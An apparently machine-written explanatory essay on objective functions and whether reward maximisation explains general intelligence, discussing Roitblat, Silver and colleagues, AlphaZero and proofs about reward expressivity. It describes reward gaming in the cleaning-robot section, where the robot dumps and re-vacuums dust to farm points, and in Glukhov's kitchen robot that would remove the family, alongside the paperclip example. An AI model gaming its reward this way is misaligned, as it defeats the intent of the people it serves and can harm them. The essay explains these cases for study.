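# Pattern recognition, general intelligence and the objective function: what is assumed when a learning system is given its goal

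## What an objective function is and what the critique claims

An objective function is a rule that gives a numerical score to what a learning system does or produces. The system learns when changes inside it raise the score, or lower it if the score measures error. Most modern artificial intelligence works this way. Programs that translate, play board games or answer questions start as large collections of arbitrary numbers, and they become useful because a computer repeatedly adjusts those numbers to improve the score. The Harvard psychologist Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, treats this improvement as what separates learning from other kinds of change. A robot's joints also change with use, but this wear is not learning because it doesn't improve anything by any measure.

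Someone has to choose the score that a learning system is trained to raise, and usually the same person has also decided what the system can perceive, what it can do and what would count as success. One line of criticism holds that these choices already contain much of what a theory of intelligence ought to explain, and that researchers who overlook them mistake success at raising a score for general intelligence. The fullest recent statement of this view, *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (Roitblat, 2025), argues that people solve most of each problem themselves and leave the machine a small, mechanical remainder. The critique combines several claims that need different kinds of evidence, and they are easier to separate once it is clear how training works.

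### Learning to predict

A model here is a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. In each cycle of training, the computer feeds the model an example and compares the output with the correct answer, and the objective turns the difference into a single number, the loss. The computer then works out whether slightly increasing each parameter would raise or lower the loss, and adjusts each one slightly in the direction that lowers it. This procedure is called gradient descent. Backpropagation is the method for calculating these effects in a network with many layers.

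Large language models begin with this kind of training, and their task is to predict the next word. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate it with the opening "So long and thanks for". Their example model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. If the text really continues with "all", the loss is the negative logarithm of 0.44, about 0.82. A model that had given "all" a probability of 0.9 would have had a loss of about 0.11, and a model that was certain of it would have had a loss of zero. Nobody has to label anything, because the text itself contains the right answer at every position. (Strictly, the units are tokens, which may be pieces of words.)

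Perplexity expresses the same quantity in a form that is easier to read. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft chapter of the textbook, define it as the inverse of the probability that a model gives to a test text, adjusted for length by taking the Nth root for a text of N words. Suppose a model gives every correct next word a probability of 1/8. A ten-word text then has probability (1/8)¹⁰, the inverse is 8¹⁰, and the tenth root of that is 8. This is the same perplexity as that of a model that chooses evenly among eight candidates each time. A lower perplexity is better. When Jurafsky and Martin trained three simple models on 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal*, the one that used only how common each word is had a perplexity of 962 on new text from the newspaper. The model that used the preceding word had a perplexity of 170, and the one that used the preceding two words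 had a perplexity of 109. They caution that a better perplexity usually goes with better performance on a practical task such as translation, but does not guarantee it.

### Learning from reward

Jurafsky and Martin describe three stages of training for a language model, and prediction is the first. In the second, the model still learns by prediction, but from examples of instructions with good responses. In the third, people usually mark which of two possible replies they prefer, and an algorithm trains the model to produce the preferred kind. This stage often uses reinforcement learning, the other main form of training, which researchers developed for systems that act.

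Reinforcement learning runs in a loop. The system finds itself in some state, meaning a description of the situation it is in. It takes an action. The environment, which is everything outside the decision-making part, moves to a new state and sends back a number, the reward. The rule that picks an action for each state is the policy, and learning consists of changing the policy so that more reward comes in over time. The quantity to maximise is the return, in which later rewards count for less:

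G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the first reward, r₁ the next, and so on, and the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2025), γ is 0.99. A system that reaches a reward of 1 after 15 steps has a return of 0.86, and one that takes 17 steps has a return of 0.84, so the discount favours speed. With γ at 0, only the immediate reward counts. Because rewards usually depend partly on chance, the goal is the highest average return.

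Murphy writes that the whole method "relies on the user to define the reward function", which makes the objective a supplied one. Gershman counts an objective as supplied if its definition depends on no feature of the system pursuing it, so the same rule could score any system. A self-generated objective depends on the system's own state, so two systems in the same surroundings could have different goals. The distinction is not sharp, because a programmer can treat an internal state such as hunger as part of the environment and write an ordinary reward for eating. Gershman concedes that this works for any self-generated objective in the proposed framework. The system Gershman proposes picks goals where it expects to do better than it has so far predicted, and loses interest once it has mastered them. The goals would be the system's own, but a person wrote the formula for choosing them, so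 there is a risk of regress.

### Patterns, models and goals

Pattern recognition means learning a mapping from inputs to outputs using regularities in examples, such as from pixels to the label "cat", or from a game screen to the joystick movement that tends to raise the score. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) contrasts it with model building, in which a learner works out how part of the world operates and uses that understanding to explain what it sees, imagine what has not happened, and plan.

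Their test case is Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between ice floes. After about 924 hours of play, a 2015 network that learned from the screen and the score earned less than a tenth of the points of a professional gamer with two hours of practice. Later versions reached 96% of the human score, but Lake and colleagues put more weight on what happens when the goal changes. They ask the reader to imagine playing for the lowest possible score, beating a friend by only a little, or touching every ice floe exactly once. A person can attempt any of these straight away, but the network would need retraining because everything it had learned was about raising one particular score.

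This was a fair description of that network, but it does not apply to every system that learns from a fixed objective. Jurafsky and Martin point out that a language model takes on a new task from a written instruction, with no change to its weights. Lake and colleagues themselves say that neural networks can build models as well as recognise patterns. With a language model, though, the instruction still comes from a user.

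The best-known definition of intelligence in the field is also based on goals. *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (McCarthy, 2007) defines intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world", a definition that takes the goals as given.

### A cleaning robot in three rooms

A small example shows how much comes before learning. Three rooms stand in a row, all dirty, and a robot starts in the middle one. Before the robot learns anything, its designer has settled the following:

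- **What counts as a state.** The robot registers which room it is in and whether each room is clean or dirty. That makes 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 states. Wet paint and sleeping cats do not figure in any of them.
- **Which moves exist.** Go left, go right, vacuum, wait.
- **What counts as clean.** A dust sensor reads below a threshold that the designer picked.
- **When to stop.** The run ends when all three rooms are clean, or after 20 steps.
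- **What pays.** The robot gets 1 point whenever a room goes from dirty to clean, with a discount factor of 0.9.

The designer also chose the learning algorithm and, before any of this, decided to deal with dirty floors by building a vacuuming robot rather than using another solution, such as a doormat.

The algorithm still has to learn a good policy. Dirt remains in 21 of the 24 states, and with four moves available in each there are 4²¹ possible policies, about 4.4 trillion. A good algorithm will find one of the best, which is to vacuum the middle room, go left, vacuum, go right twice, and vacuum. The mirror image does equally well. The robot earns points at steps 0, 2 and 5, for a return of 1 + 0.81 + 0.59 = 2.40. Going left before vacuuming the middle room would give only 2.22. A visitor who watched the robot clean the nearest dirt first might well call it intelligent.

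Now change the reward and leave everything else alone.

| Reward | Best behaviour from the middle room | Return | Rooms still dirty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point per room cleaned | Vacuum, go left, vacuum, go right twice, vacuum | 2.40 | None |
| The same, minus 0.6 for each move between rooms | Vacuum, go left, vacuum, then wait | 1.27 | One |
| 1 point for each step that ends in the left-hand room | Go left and stay there | 8.78 | Two or three |

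In the second case the last room is two moves away, and the penalty for getting there is larger than the point the robot would earn. In the third the robot stays in the left-hand room, and whether it vacuums there makes no difference to its return. All three robots have the same sensors, moves and algorithm, and each does as well as its reward allows. The visitor would probably call the third one broken, but that judgment depends on the visitor's own idea of what the robot is for, which happens to match the first reward and not the third.

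### Three claims

The explanatory claim is that showing how a system achieves a goal does not explain why it has that goal. The first reward explains the robot's route but not why floors should be clean, and the third shows that the same procedure will pursue a pointless aim just as well. Roitblat directs the claim at definitions of intelligence as the maximisation of "a certain quantity", and asks who specifies the quantity and why maximising that one should be a sign of intelligence. The claim applies most directly to the hypothesis in *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) that maximising reward is enough to produce the abilities that make up intelligence.

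McCarthy's definition can be defended on the ground that no theory explains everything, just as an account of how an engine turns fuel into motion need not say where the car is going. This defence seems right for the definition, since McCarthy set out to describe means. It is less convincing for general intelligence, because much human thought takes place before there is a definite goal to pursue. Roitblat borrows the distinction between well-structured and ill-structured problems from Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI. In a well-structured problem, such as chess or the robot's three rooms, the possible states, the permitted moves and the test of success are all given in advance. The threat of flooding in Venice is ill-structured. One could raise the city, build barriers at the entrance to the lagoon or try to reduce the carbon in the atmosphere, and each of these is a different problem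 with a different test of success. How serious an objection the explanatory claim is depends on whether "general intelligence" includes choosing among such problems, which is partly a decision about how to use the term.

The credit claim is that observers count the designer's work as the machine's, and Roitblat calls this uncounted work "anthropogenic debt". For generative AI, the paper lists seventeen human contributions, from the training data and the number of layers to the choice of problems and the wording of the prompt. It lists only one machine contribution, the adjustment of parameters. On this view, praising the machine for the result is like crediting someone with running a marathon after they were driven to within a few feet of the finish. Roitblat had made the same charge about AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program, in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021). AlphaZero's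 makers described it as learning from a blank slate, but they had given it the rules, the board position as input, the legal moves as the only possible outputs and a method for searching the tree of future moves. The essay argues that reward can select only among actions that already exist. For example, none of the robot's 4.4 trillion policies includes opening a window, so reward could not select that action.

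McCarthy had noticed something similar in MYCIN, a 1974 program that, within its limits, diagnosed blood infections better than medical students or practising doctors. Its categories covered bacteria, symptoms and treatments but not patients, death or events in time. The experts its builders interviewed knew about all of these, and the builders had to force what they heard into the program's narrower categories.

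People do leave these contributions out when they talk about such systems, but a count of seventeen to one is a poor way to weigh them. In a large language model, the machine's one entry covers billions of numbers that no designer could have written down. A similar list for any human being would include many contributions from evolution and schooling, and people do not normally discount those when judging someone's intelligence. Roitblat also concludes that models this dependent on people cannot be generally intelligent. The list does not establish that, because it covers only who did what in systems built by early 2025, and a machine could in principle take over some of the entries.

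The inference claim is that a high score does not show how the system reached it or how far the ability extends. A second robot, with no working sensors, might play back the six moves of the best route. Starting from the middle room, it would score 2.40, as the first robot does. If both started in the left-hand room, the first would clean all three rooms, but the second would vacuum, bump into the wall, vacuum the same floor again, drive through the middle room without stopping and clean the last one. A third robot might carry a map and plan its route afresh each time. It would also score 2.40, and would differ from the first only when given a new instruction, such as to leave the middle room until last, which the first would need retraining to follow.

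Roitblat argues that concluding a system has general intelligence because it passed a test that a generally intelligent system would pass is the fallacy of affirming the consequent, since other causes could have produced the same result. The defenders of current AI quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* answer that people judge one another's intelligence from behaviour too, and that evidence accumulates even though no single test settles the matter. The defenders' general argument is stronger, because very little knowledge of the world rests on strict deduction, and a result can strongly support one explanation once someone has ruled out its rivals. Moving the robots to a different starting room helps to rule out rival explanations. Roitblat's abstract calls it "impossible" to infer the method from the success. That is true of a single score on familiar problems,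 but it is too strong if it covers series of well-chosen tests, and Roitblat also calls for experiments designed to show whether a competence is general.

All three claims are separate from the more familiar worry that a designer may specify the wrong goal. If the robot is given a fifth move, emptying its dust bin on the spot, and keeps the first reward, its best policy is to vacuum the middle room, tip the dust out and vacuum it up again until time runs out. This earns a return of 4.62 but doesn't get the flat clean. Murphy's survey classes such cases as reward hacking, along with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's imagined machine that turns the whole world into a paper clip factory because its user asked for as many paper clips as possible. A better reward would stop the robot from doing this, but the designer would still have supplied both the reward and the frame around it. The trick also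 counts slightly against the credit claim, since the designer neither planned nor wanted it.

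## The argument that reward explains intelligence, and the charge that it is circular

The cleaning robot learned very little because its task involved only three rooms and four moves. Silver and colleagues, four reinforcement learning researchers then at DeepMind, argue that in a world as complex as the real one, maximizing an equally simple reward would require nearly every ability that people call intelligence. They support this claim by reasoning about what a system would need to be able to do to collect as much reward as possible, not by experiment. Their critics reply that this reasoning is circular.

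### From hunger to general intelligence

Researchers have usually given each ability its own objective, such as labelling photographs for vision or parsing sentences for language. Silver and colleagues propose a single objective for all of them. They hypothesise that intelligence and its abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward" by an agent (a system that makes decisions) acting in its environment.

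Silver and colleagues' main example is a squirrel whose only reward is not being hungry. To avoid hunger, it has to tell good nuts from bad, handle them on branches and in snow, choose where to hide them, remember the hiding places and mislead other squirrels about them. Perception, motor control, planning, memory and some social intelligence all serve this one goal, and none needs a separate objective. They think this explains more than the usual approach does. A theory of vision as labelling can describe how an animal tells a crocodile from a log, but the reward also explains why the animal needs to, which is to avoid being eaten. Different rewards in different surroundings would account for differences between species, such as echolocation in bats and tool use in chimpanzees.

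"Reward is enough" argues that abilities will appear as by-products of a reward that nobody designed to produce them. This is much stronger than the trivial version of the idea, which the paper sets aside, that one can get a particular behaviour by rewarding exactly that behaviour and that any behaviour formally maximises some reward. Suppose an agent receives 1 point whenever it collects a round pebble. To do this really well, it might have to recognise pebbles, find beaches, understand tides, persuade people to help, quarry and shape new pebbles, invent machinery and found a company. The paper infers that the emergence of intelligence may be "quite robust" to the choice of reward. General intelligence would follow in the same way, because a long life in one complicated world creates so many subgoals that even an agent rewarded only for its battery life would have to become good at pursuing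 goals of almost any kind.

All of this concerns what a successful reward maximiser would be able to do. Whether a real system could learn to become one is a separate question. "Reward is enough" only conjectures that powerful learning agents in complex environments will in practice develop sophisticated intelligence. It gives no guarantee of how much experience this would take, and it acknowledges that one can construct environments in which learning fails.

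They also consider whether something other than reward could be enough to produce intelligence. They think prediction alone cannot produce goal-directed intelligence, because a system that only predicts has no principle for choosing actions. Learning from records of behaviour is limited by what the records contain, and a large collection of data on squirrels gathering nuts is unlikely to show how to build a nut harvester. They fit evolution into their argument by treating reproductive success as one possible reward. On their account, evolution shaped the brain a baby is born with, and learning from internal rewards turns it into an adult brain. Some knowledge has to be there from the start, since a newborn gazelle may have to run from a lion before it has learned anything. They write that this knowledge comes from evolution in animals and from design in machines.

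"Reward Is Enough" states that it "does not delve into the nature of the agent", and its definitions make this a large omission. Under those definitions, even the body, the senses and the muscles are part of the environment, along with the source of the reward. The argument therefore starts after something has already settled what the squirrel can perceive, what it can do and what it wants.

### Is the hypothesis true by definition?

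Roitblat, replying in TechTalks, sets three statements from the paper side by side:

- Maximising reward is enough to produce intelligence.
- Intelligence is a flexible ability to achieve goals.
- The measure of success is the amount of reward.

Together they amount to the claim that maximising reward is enough to produce the ability to maximise reward. Roitblat compares this to a joke in Molière's play *The Imaginary Invalid*, in which a candidate for a medical degree explains why opium puts people to sleep by saying it has a sleep-inducing power, which only renames the effect.

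Richard Sutton, one of the four authors and a founder of reinforcement learning, told the psychologist Stephen Hanson in an interview (AIhub, *What is AI?*, 2021) that anything with a general computational ability to maximise reward is intelligent "almost by definition". This more or less concedes the point about the word "intelligence". If he is right, no observation could count against the hypothesis as a statement about intelligence in general.

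But the hypothesis also covers particular abilities, such as memory and language, which can be defined without mentioning reward. Whether a squirrel needs memory to avoid hunger depends on its environment. If nuts lay everywhere all year round, it could stay full without remembering anything. Explaining memory by hunger also leads to predictions that could turn out to be false, for instance that animals that hide food should remember places better than close relatives that don't. Explaining opium's effect by its "sleep-inducing virtue" leads to no prediction beyond sleep. To this extent the charge of circularity fails.

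Silver and colleagues still argue in a circle in places. They write that if an environment requires social intelligence, reward maximisation will produce it. But a perfect maximiser does whatever its environment requires, so the same would be true of flying or photosynthesis. It remains to be discovered which environments and rewards require which abilities. Silver and colleagues make one bold claim about this, that the natural world is complex enough for even a seemingly innocuous reward to require intelligence.

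In *Reward is not enough*, Glukhov (2022), an AI researcher at the bank JPMorgan Chase, questions whether reproductive success drove evolution toward intelligence, pointing out that plants are the most successful organisms on Earth by biomass, with bacteria a distant second. Biomass is a crude measure of reproductive success, but the example is still awkward for Silver and colleagues, because plants live in the same rich world as squirrels and thrive with nothing much like planning or language. Silver and colleagues could answer that growing towards the light is a form of intelligence too, but that would protect the hypothesis from every counterexample and so make it circular again. They could instead reasonably answer that a plant lacks the machinery to do anything cleverer. But then the difference between a plant and a squirrel lies in the nature of the agent, which is the subject they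 set aside.

When Hanson asked why the paper had nothing on how a system builds internal models, Sutton told AIhub, "Reward is enough for the problem, in my eyes, not for the solution." He added that the theory concerns what a mind computes and why, but leaves open how. This thesis is more modest than the paper's title suggests. The conjecture about learning agents goes further. It is not circular, because it predicts that certain machines will develop certain abilities, and that prediction could turn out to be false.

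### Explanations after the fact

More fundamentally, Roitblat objects that a theorist can always find a reward once the behaviour is known. The precedent is *Verbal Behavior*, in which the psychologist B. F. Skinner tried to explain speech through past rewards. The linguist Noam Chomsky attacked it in 1959. Suppose someone looks at a painting and says "Dutch". Skinner had to assume that some feature of the painting had previously brought a reward for that word. But if the person had said "crooked", "hideous" or "let's get some lunch", Skinner would have had to assume the same about some other feature, so his account does not explain why the person said "Dutch" instead.

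The biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin made a similar complaint in 1979 about colleagues who assumed that every trait of an organism was an adaptation. They drew an analogy with the richly decorated, roughly triangular surfaces where the arches of St Mark's in Venice meet. These surfaces are a by-product of using arches and were decorated afterwards, though a visitor might suppose that the architect planned the building around them. Some mental abilities could likewise have arisen as side effects of something else that evolution favoured.

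These objections have much less force against artificial agents than against accounts of people. An engineer writes down a program's reward before training starts, so anyone can predict what the program will learn and then check the prediction. Nobody has a written specification of a person's reward. Sutton told AIhub that "we don't know what our rewards are" and that they probably include understanding the world for its own sake. This may well be true, but it lets a theorist add a reward wherever one seems to be missing. Glukhov's example is the typical innovator, whose expected financial return is probably close to zero or even slightly negative. A theorist can account for the innovator by adding a sense of calling to the reward, but must then explain why so few people feel it. Silver and colleagues' account of language has the same weakness. They list benefits that speech could bring,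 such as heeding a warning or negotiating for food, but give no evidence that these benefits produced language.

They deny that their view is behaviourism, arguing that a reinforcement learning agent can build up and use internal states. Glukhov answers that even the most radical behaviourists accepted that such states exist and only doubted their value in explanation. The denial seems fair as a description of research in the field, much of which is about algorithms for learning internal values and models. The hypothesis itself, however, mentions only an agent, an environment and a reward.

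### What people gave AlphaZero

A third precedent concerns assumptions hidden in a program's design. In 1986 the psychologists David Rumelhart and James McClelland trained a network to turn English verbs into the past tense, which seemed to show that a general learning method could pick up grammar. Two years later, Joel Lachter and Thomas Bever showed that the way the verbs' sounds were coded already contained the information the network needed. They called this hidden help TRICS, for "the representations it crucially supposes". Roitblat finds something similar in Skinner's laboratory. Pigeons peck at a lit key in a dark box even without a reward, so the experimenters had, by luck, chosen a response that the birds were ready to make.

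The main success that Silver and colleagues cite is AlphaZero, a board-game program. Its reward is 0 until the last move of a game, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. Roitblat's essay lets us list what AlphaZero's designers supplied, and Sutton's answers to Hanson describe what the program learned.

| Part of the program | Source | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
| The board position as input | Designers | The program perceives the pieces and nothing else |
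| Legal moves as the only outputs | Designers | It cannot stack the stones or throw the board on the floor |
| The rules, including turn-taking | Designers | It can work out the position that follows any move |
| Tree search | Designers | It looks ahead along branches of moves and replies |
| Self-play | Designers | It practises against itself |
| +1 for a win, −1 for a loss | Designers | What counts as success |
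| The value function | Learning | How well a given position is going |
| The policy | Learning | Which moves look promising |

The upper rows of the table support Roitblat's charge that AlphaZero did not start from a blank slate. But they do not show what Lachter and Bever found in the past-tense network, where the coding of the input held much of the answer. Neither a list of the stones' positions on a Go board nor the rules of the game reveal who is winning. AlphaZero learned to balance influence against territory and to play safely when ahead, and it found new opening sequences. In *Richard Sutton* (2025), Sutton, who plays chess, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel he was impressed that AlphaZero would give up pieces for a better position and wait patiently for the advantage to pay off. The table lists none of these skills among the things the designers supplied. An untrained copy of AlphaZero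 has all of those things, and it would play badly.

The designers' contributions are also of two kinds. The rules, the turn-taking and the winning condition define the game. A child learning Go gets these from a teacher too, and it would be odd to hold that against the child. Tree search and self-play are ways of becoming good at the game, so by supplying them the designers did part of the work. They also chose methods that suit a particular kind of game. Roitblat notes there is no evidence that AlphaZero could learn Monopoly or even parchisi.

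Roitblat's point that reward can only select among existing actions is correct for single moves, but it overstates the designers' contribution. The first four stones in a game of Go can be played in nearly 17 billion different sequences. Supplying the individual moves does not earn the designers much credit for the sequences the system learned to play.

### Ill-structured problems and anthropogenic debt

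Go and chess are as well-structured as problems get. Roitblat points out that they also involve no chance or hidden information and don't depend on the physical pieces. Even so, Roitblat argues, computers could not play expert chess until someone thought of representing the game as a tree of moves and countermoves. The remaining task was then to search the tree efficiently.

Bongard problems, a family of visual puzzles, show how people turn an open problem into a closed one. Each puzzle has six simple drawings on the left and six on the right, and the task is to name a feature that every drawing on one side has and every drawing on the other lacks. The answer could be any visual relationship, so the solver has no list of possibilities to go through. In 2018 Sergii Kharagorgiev got a neural network to do fairly well on a simplified version. The network first trained on a million images built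 from 24 basic drawing units. It then saw five drawings from each side and had to choose which of two further drawings belonged on the left. In Roitblat's view, most of the intelligence was Kharagorgiev's, because choosing between two drawings is a different and much easier task than working out what to look for.

Such work is part of the anthropogenic debt. To count as generally intelligent, a system would have to eliminate this debt by creating its own representations and ways of judging success. The objective function is only part of the debt. Roitblat quotes the computer scientist Pedro Domingos's formula that learning equals representation plus evaluation plus optimisation, and argues that people provide the first two.

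People can easily overstate how much a human contribution explains. Roitblat cites a 2024 trial in which a language model working alone diagnosed cases better than doctors who could use the same model. The researchers had spent considerable time refining the prompt for the model working alone, and Roitblat concludes that the writer of the prompt provided the difference in intelligence. The prompt may well explain why the model did better alone than the doctors did with it, but unless it contained the diagnoses, it does not explain how the model reached them.

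The pebble collector is the best answer that Silver and colleagues have to this part of the critique. Nobody tells the collector that tides matter, or whether to search more beaches or open a quarry, a choice much like the one between raising Venice and building flood barriers. It has a definite test of success, the number of pebbles, but it would have to work out for itself which states of the world to track and which plans to consider. Supplying an objective therefore does not make every problem that arises under it well-structured. A rule that gives 1 point per pebble also contains no knowledge of quarrying, so the designer who wrote it would deserve hardly any credit if the collector opened a quarry.

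However, before the agent has learned anything, some device has to recognise a round pebble and register that the agent has collected it. Whoever builds this device has already solved a version of the first task on the list. A kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness, another of the paper's examples, also needs something to judge how clean the kitchen is. According to a footnote, a person might do this by occasional inspection. The pebble example is also only a thought experiment. It shows that a quarry would be useful to a pebble collector, but not that a learning system would ever discover this.

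Glukhov uses the kitchen robot to question robustness itself. Silver and colleagues write that a robot maximising cleanliness must develop language, to predict mess from conversation, and social intelligence, to encourage children to make less mess. Glukhov replies that the robot could instead get rid of the utensils, the pets, the children and their parents. The goal in this case is badly chosen, but the case is also a counterexample, because a robot that had emptied the house would no longer need language or social intelligence. To prevent this, a designer has to add constraints and check them again whenever the family gains a child or a pet. The reward could include the family's displeasure, but then people would be supplying much more than a simple signal. Glukhov adds that real goals conflict and have no common unit. Silver and colleagues hold that a single number can express such trade-offs,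 but Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley (2022) dispute this in *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*.

If robustness holds, though, and almost any reward would lead to intelligence, the credit claim would be weaker, because the designer's choice of reward would contribute little to the resulting abilities. The explanatory claim would still be unanswered. If hunger and pebbles both lead to memory and planning, then a theory of how rewards produce those abilities cannot explain why an agent cares about pebbles. Sutton seems content with this. When Patel asked what a general agent's reward would be, Sutton replied, "The reward function is arbitrary", and gave the examples of winning for chess and nuts for a squirrel, perhaps with something extra for understanding one's surroundings. That is enough for an engineer building a useful machine, but a theory of general intelligence needs more if general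 intelligence includes deciding what is worth doing.

### Where agents and their goals come from

Some critics think that even the word "agent" assumes too much. Weinbaum and Veitas (2015), in *Open Ended Intelligence*, start from the widely used definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. This definition assumes a boundary between the agent and its surroundings, an existing environment, a goal that makes some outcomes better than others, and some initial ability to match actions to observations. They argue that general intelligence begins before problem solving, "in the formation or identification of the problems to be solved".

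They also explain why a more general goal would not help. A goal that included all others would be absurd, because any step towards one part would be a step away from another. To have a goal is to take a particular point of view, and they want to know how an agent comes to have one. They answer that agents, goals and the distinction between self and surroundings develop together and gradually, somewhat as a baby learns to speak by making sounds that at first have no clear meaning. They admit that their concept "can never be spoken of clearly" and that each assumption they give up makes it harder to formalise, so it is difficult to know what would count as evidence against it. Their diagnosis is easier to assess, and it fits the 2021 paper well, because nearly everything they want explained is something Silver and colleagues assign to the environment.

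Sutton has since co-written a paper that raises a related objection, *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (Rafiee and Sutton, 2026). The enactive approach in cognitive science treats perceiving and thinking as things a living body does to keep itself going. Food and poison matter to an organism because it can die, whatever anyone else thinks about them. Rafiee and Sutton ask whether AI systems can judge how well they are doing, and whether the standards they judge by are their own. A system that learns from labelled examples meets neither condition. A control system can track its distance from a target, but an engineer sets that target. Reinforcement learning goes further, because the agent can judge a whole course of action by its eventual consequences, but its standards still come from outside, through the reward function. Rafiee and Sutton mention research on systems that reward themselves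 for learning or construct their own goals, and conclude that no system has yet achieved autonomy in the full enactive sense.

They leave open what self-maintenance would mean for a machine, and suggest battery charge, intact hardware or learned competence as possibilities. Writing one of these into a reward function would not be enough. A robot that loses points when its battery runs flat differs from an animal that starves, because someone can recharge the robot and it will carry on as before.

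It is less clear that intelligence requires standards of one's own. A reader commenting on the LessWrong post *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* objects that requiring them confuses intelligence with life. Bacteria pursue goals of their own, such as finding food, but are not intelligent, while "an intelligent servant is quite conceivable". The servant example seems right about competence, since someone who carries out another person's wishes with great skill is not stupid. The enactive objection is more convincing as an account of the autonomy machines lack than as a reason to deny that they are intelligent.

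Evolution offers an answer to where animals' goals come from. Squirrels dislike hunger because those that disliked it left more descendants. The regress of objectives ends there, because evolution has no objective of its own to explain. Lines that leave no descendants disappear, and nobody had to choose reproduction as a goal for this to happen.

This helps the reward hypothesis less than it might seem. Unlike a learning agent, a gene or a species receives no reward signal and makes no decisions. Following the biologist Richard Dawkins, Roitblat notes that selection works on genes, which are not capable of intelligence. Glukhov adds that most genetic changes do not affect fitness, and that evolution has no direction and often does not increase complexity. On this view, reproduction keeps the process running but is not its objective. Silver and colleagues say only that one can understand evolution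 as maximising fitness "at an abstract level", and the description may be useful at that level. But natural selection then explains the squirrel's goals, and reward becomes part of the explanation only once the squirrel has them.

For artificial agents the regress starts again, because their reward comes from a person instead of evolution. Hunger helps keep the squirrel alive, but pebbles do nothing for the pebble collector and matter, if at all, to whoever wrote the reward. This difference remains even if one traces the machine's goals back to evolution through the goals of the person who made it.

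### Could a system learn the frame as well?

In later interviews Sutton has moved closer to the critics' view of what present systems lack. Patel asked whether reward carries enough information for everything a person picks up in a new job. Sutton answered that people learn from all their data, not just from reward, and that they build a model of the world by doing things and seeing what happens. Sutton also said that when a system generalises well, it is because researchers tried different representations until they found one that worked. "Humans did it," Sutton said, since gradient descent solves the problems it is given, but nothing in it favours solutions that carry over to other problems. This is very close to Roitblat's idea of anthropogenic debt. Patel objected that language models had gone from failing at basic mathematics to solving many kinds of olympiad problems, and that coding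 models were learning to choose designs that programmers like. Sutton replied that nobody knows enough about what these models have seen to tell whether they are generalising. That is a reason for caution, but it does not explain the improvement.

In 2026 Sutton returned to games in a conversation published as *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. Programs can plan in Go because people already know how each move changes the board, and they can plan in mathematics because a proof language such as Lean fixes what each step does. Sutton said the field still lacked the ability to learn a model of the world and then plan with it, though there might be a counterexample. DeepMind's MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns its own model of the game and searches with it, is arguably one. Javed, Sutton's former student and co-founder of their company Oak Lab, narrowed the claim to planning with abstractions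 that the system has discovered itself. Elite athletes, for instance, often have private terms for very specific things they do, and sometimes have no words for them at all. Sutton thinks nobody can write down the right abstractions in advance, because they depend on the world the agent is in.

Roitblat and Sutton therefore agree that a general intelligence must form its own representations and that people still do much of this for machines. They disagree about whether learning can produce these representations. Roitblat argues in his TechTalks essay that reinforcement learning cannot, because it only selects among existing candidates. In evolution, mutation and the mixing of parents' genes keep producing new candidates, and without them a mouse in a cave will not turn into a bat, however great the reward for flying.

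One of Sutton and Javed's proposals, a method they call continual backprop, includes a source of new candidates. Ordinary backpropagation starts from random weights and gradually uses up the variety they provide. Continual backprop keeps adding units with random weights, and further training tests whether they are useful. Roitblat's argument that selection cannot create what it selects from therefore does not apply to such a system. Experiments would have to show whether these units could ever add up to a new way of framing a problem rather than a better fit to the old one, and the reward used to decide which units are useful would still come from outside the system.

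## What can be proved about rewards and goals

Roitblat's complaint that a theorist can always find a reward once the behaviour is known is mathematically true. For any policy, such as that of a robot that drives into the same wall for ever, we can define a reward that is 1 whenever the robot does what the policy prescribes and 0 otherwise. With a discount factor of 0.9, a robot that always follows the policy receives 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which adds up to 10. A robot that departs from it only at the first step receives 9. A later departure reduces the total by less, but every departure reduces it, so driving into the wall is optimal under this reward.

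Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, also prove that every policy that takes a fixed action in each state maximises some reward function whose only values are 0 and −1. Calling a system with such a policy a reward maximiser therefore gives no information about it unless we limit which rewards count.

One sensible limit is that the reward must be set before the behaviour appears, as it is when an engineer trains a program. Another is that the reward should be much shorter than the behaviour it explains. "One point per room cleaned" is short, yet it determines the cleaning robot's choices in all 24 states. A reward built to fit an arbitrary policy has to list the right action in every state, so it only restates the policy and leaves nothing to learn.

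The same difficulty arises in inverse reinforcement learning, the task of working out an agent's reward by watching what it does. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) described the full set of rewards under which a given policy is optimal. That set always includes a reward of zero for everything. Under that reward, all 4.4 trillion of the cleaning robot's policies have a return of 0, so all are optimal. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) still calls the problem "inherently ill-posed" for this reason.

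Watching an agent in more than one environment helps to identify its reward. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) argues that several experiments together can narrow the possibilities, although no single experiment can rule out a constant reward. Some ambiguity remains even then. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for being in four different states lead to the same choices as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, because subtracting 1 from each reward and dividing by 3 changes neither the order of the states nor the relative sizes of the gaps between their rewards. Sutton says that people do not know what their own rewards are. More data alone would not settle this, because one person's behaviour in one set of circumstances is compatible with infinitely many rewards.

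### Goals that no reward can express

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that there is not a reward for every goal, even if there is one for every policy. They imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind and can convey it to a learner, Bob, only by writing a reward. Her task may be a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of the sequences of states and actions that Bob might go through. The reward must be Markov, the standard kind in reinforcement learning, which means that it depends only on the present step.

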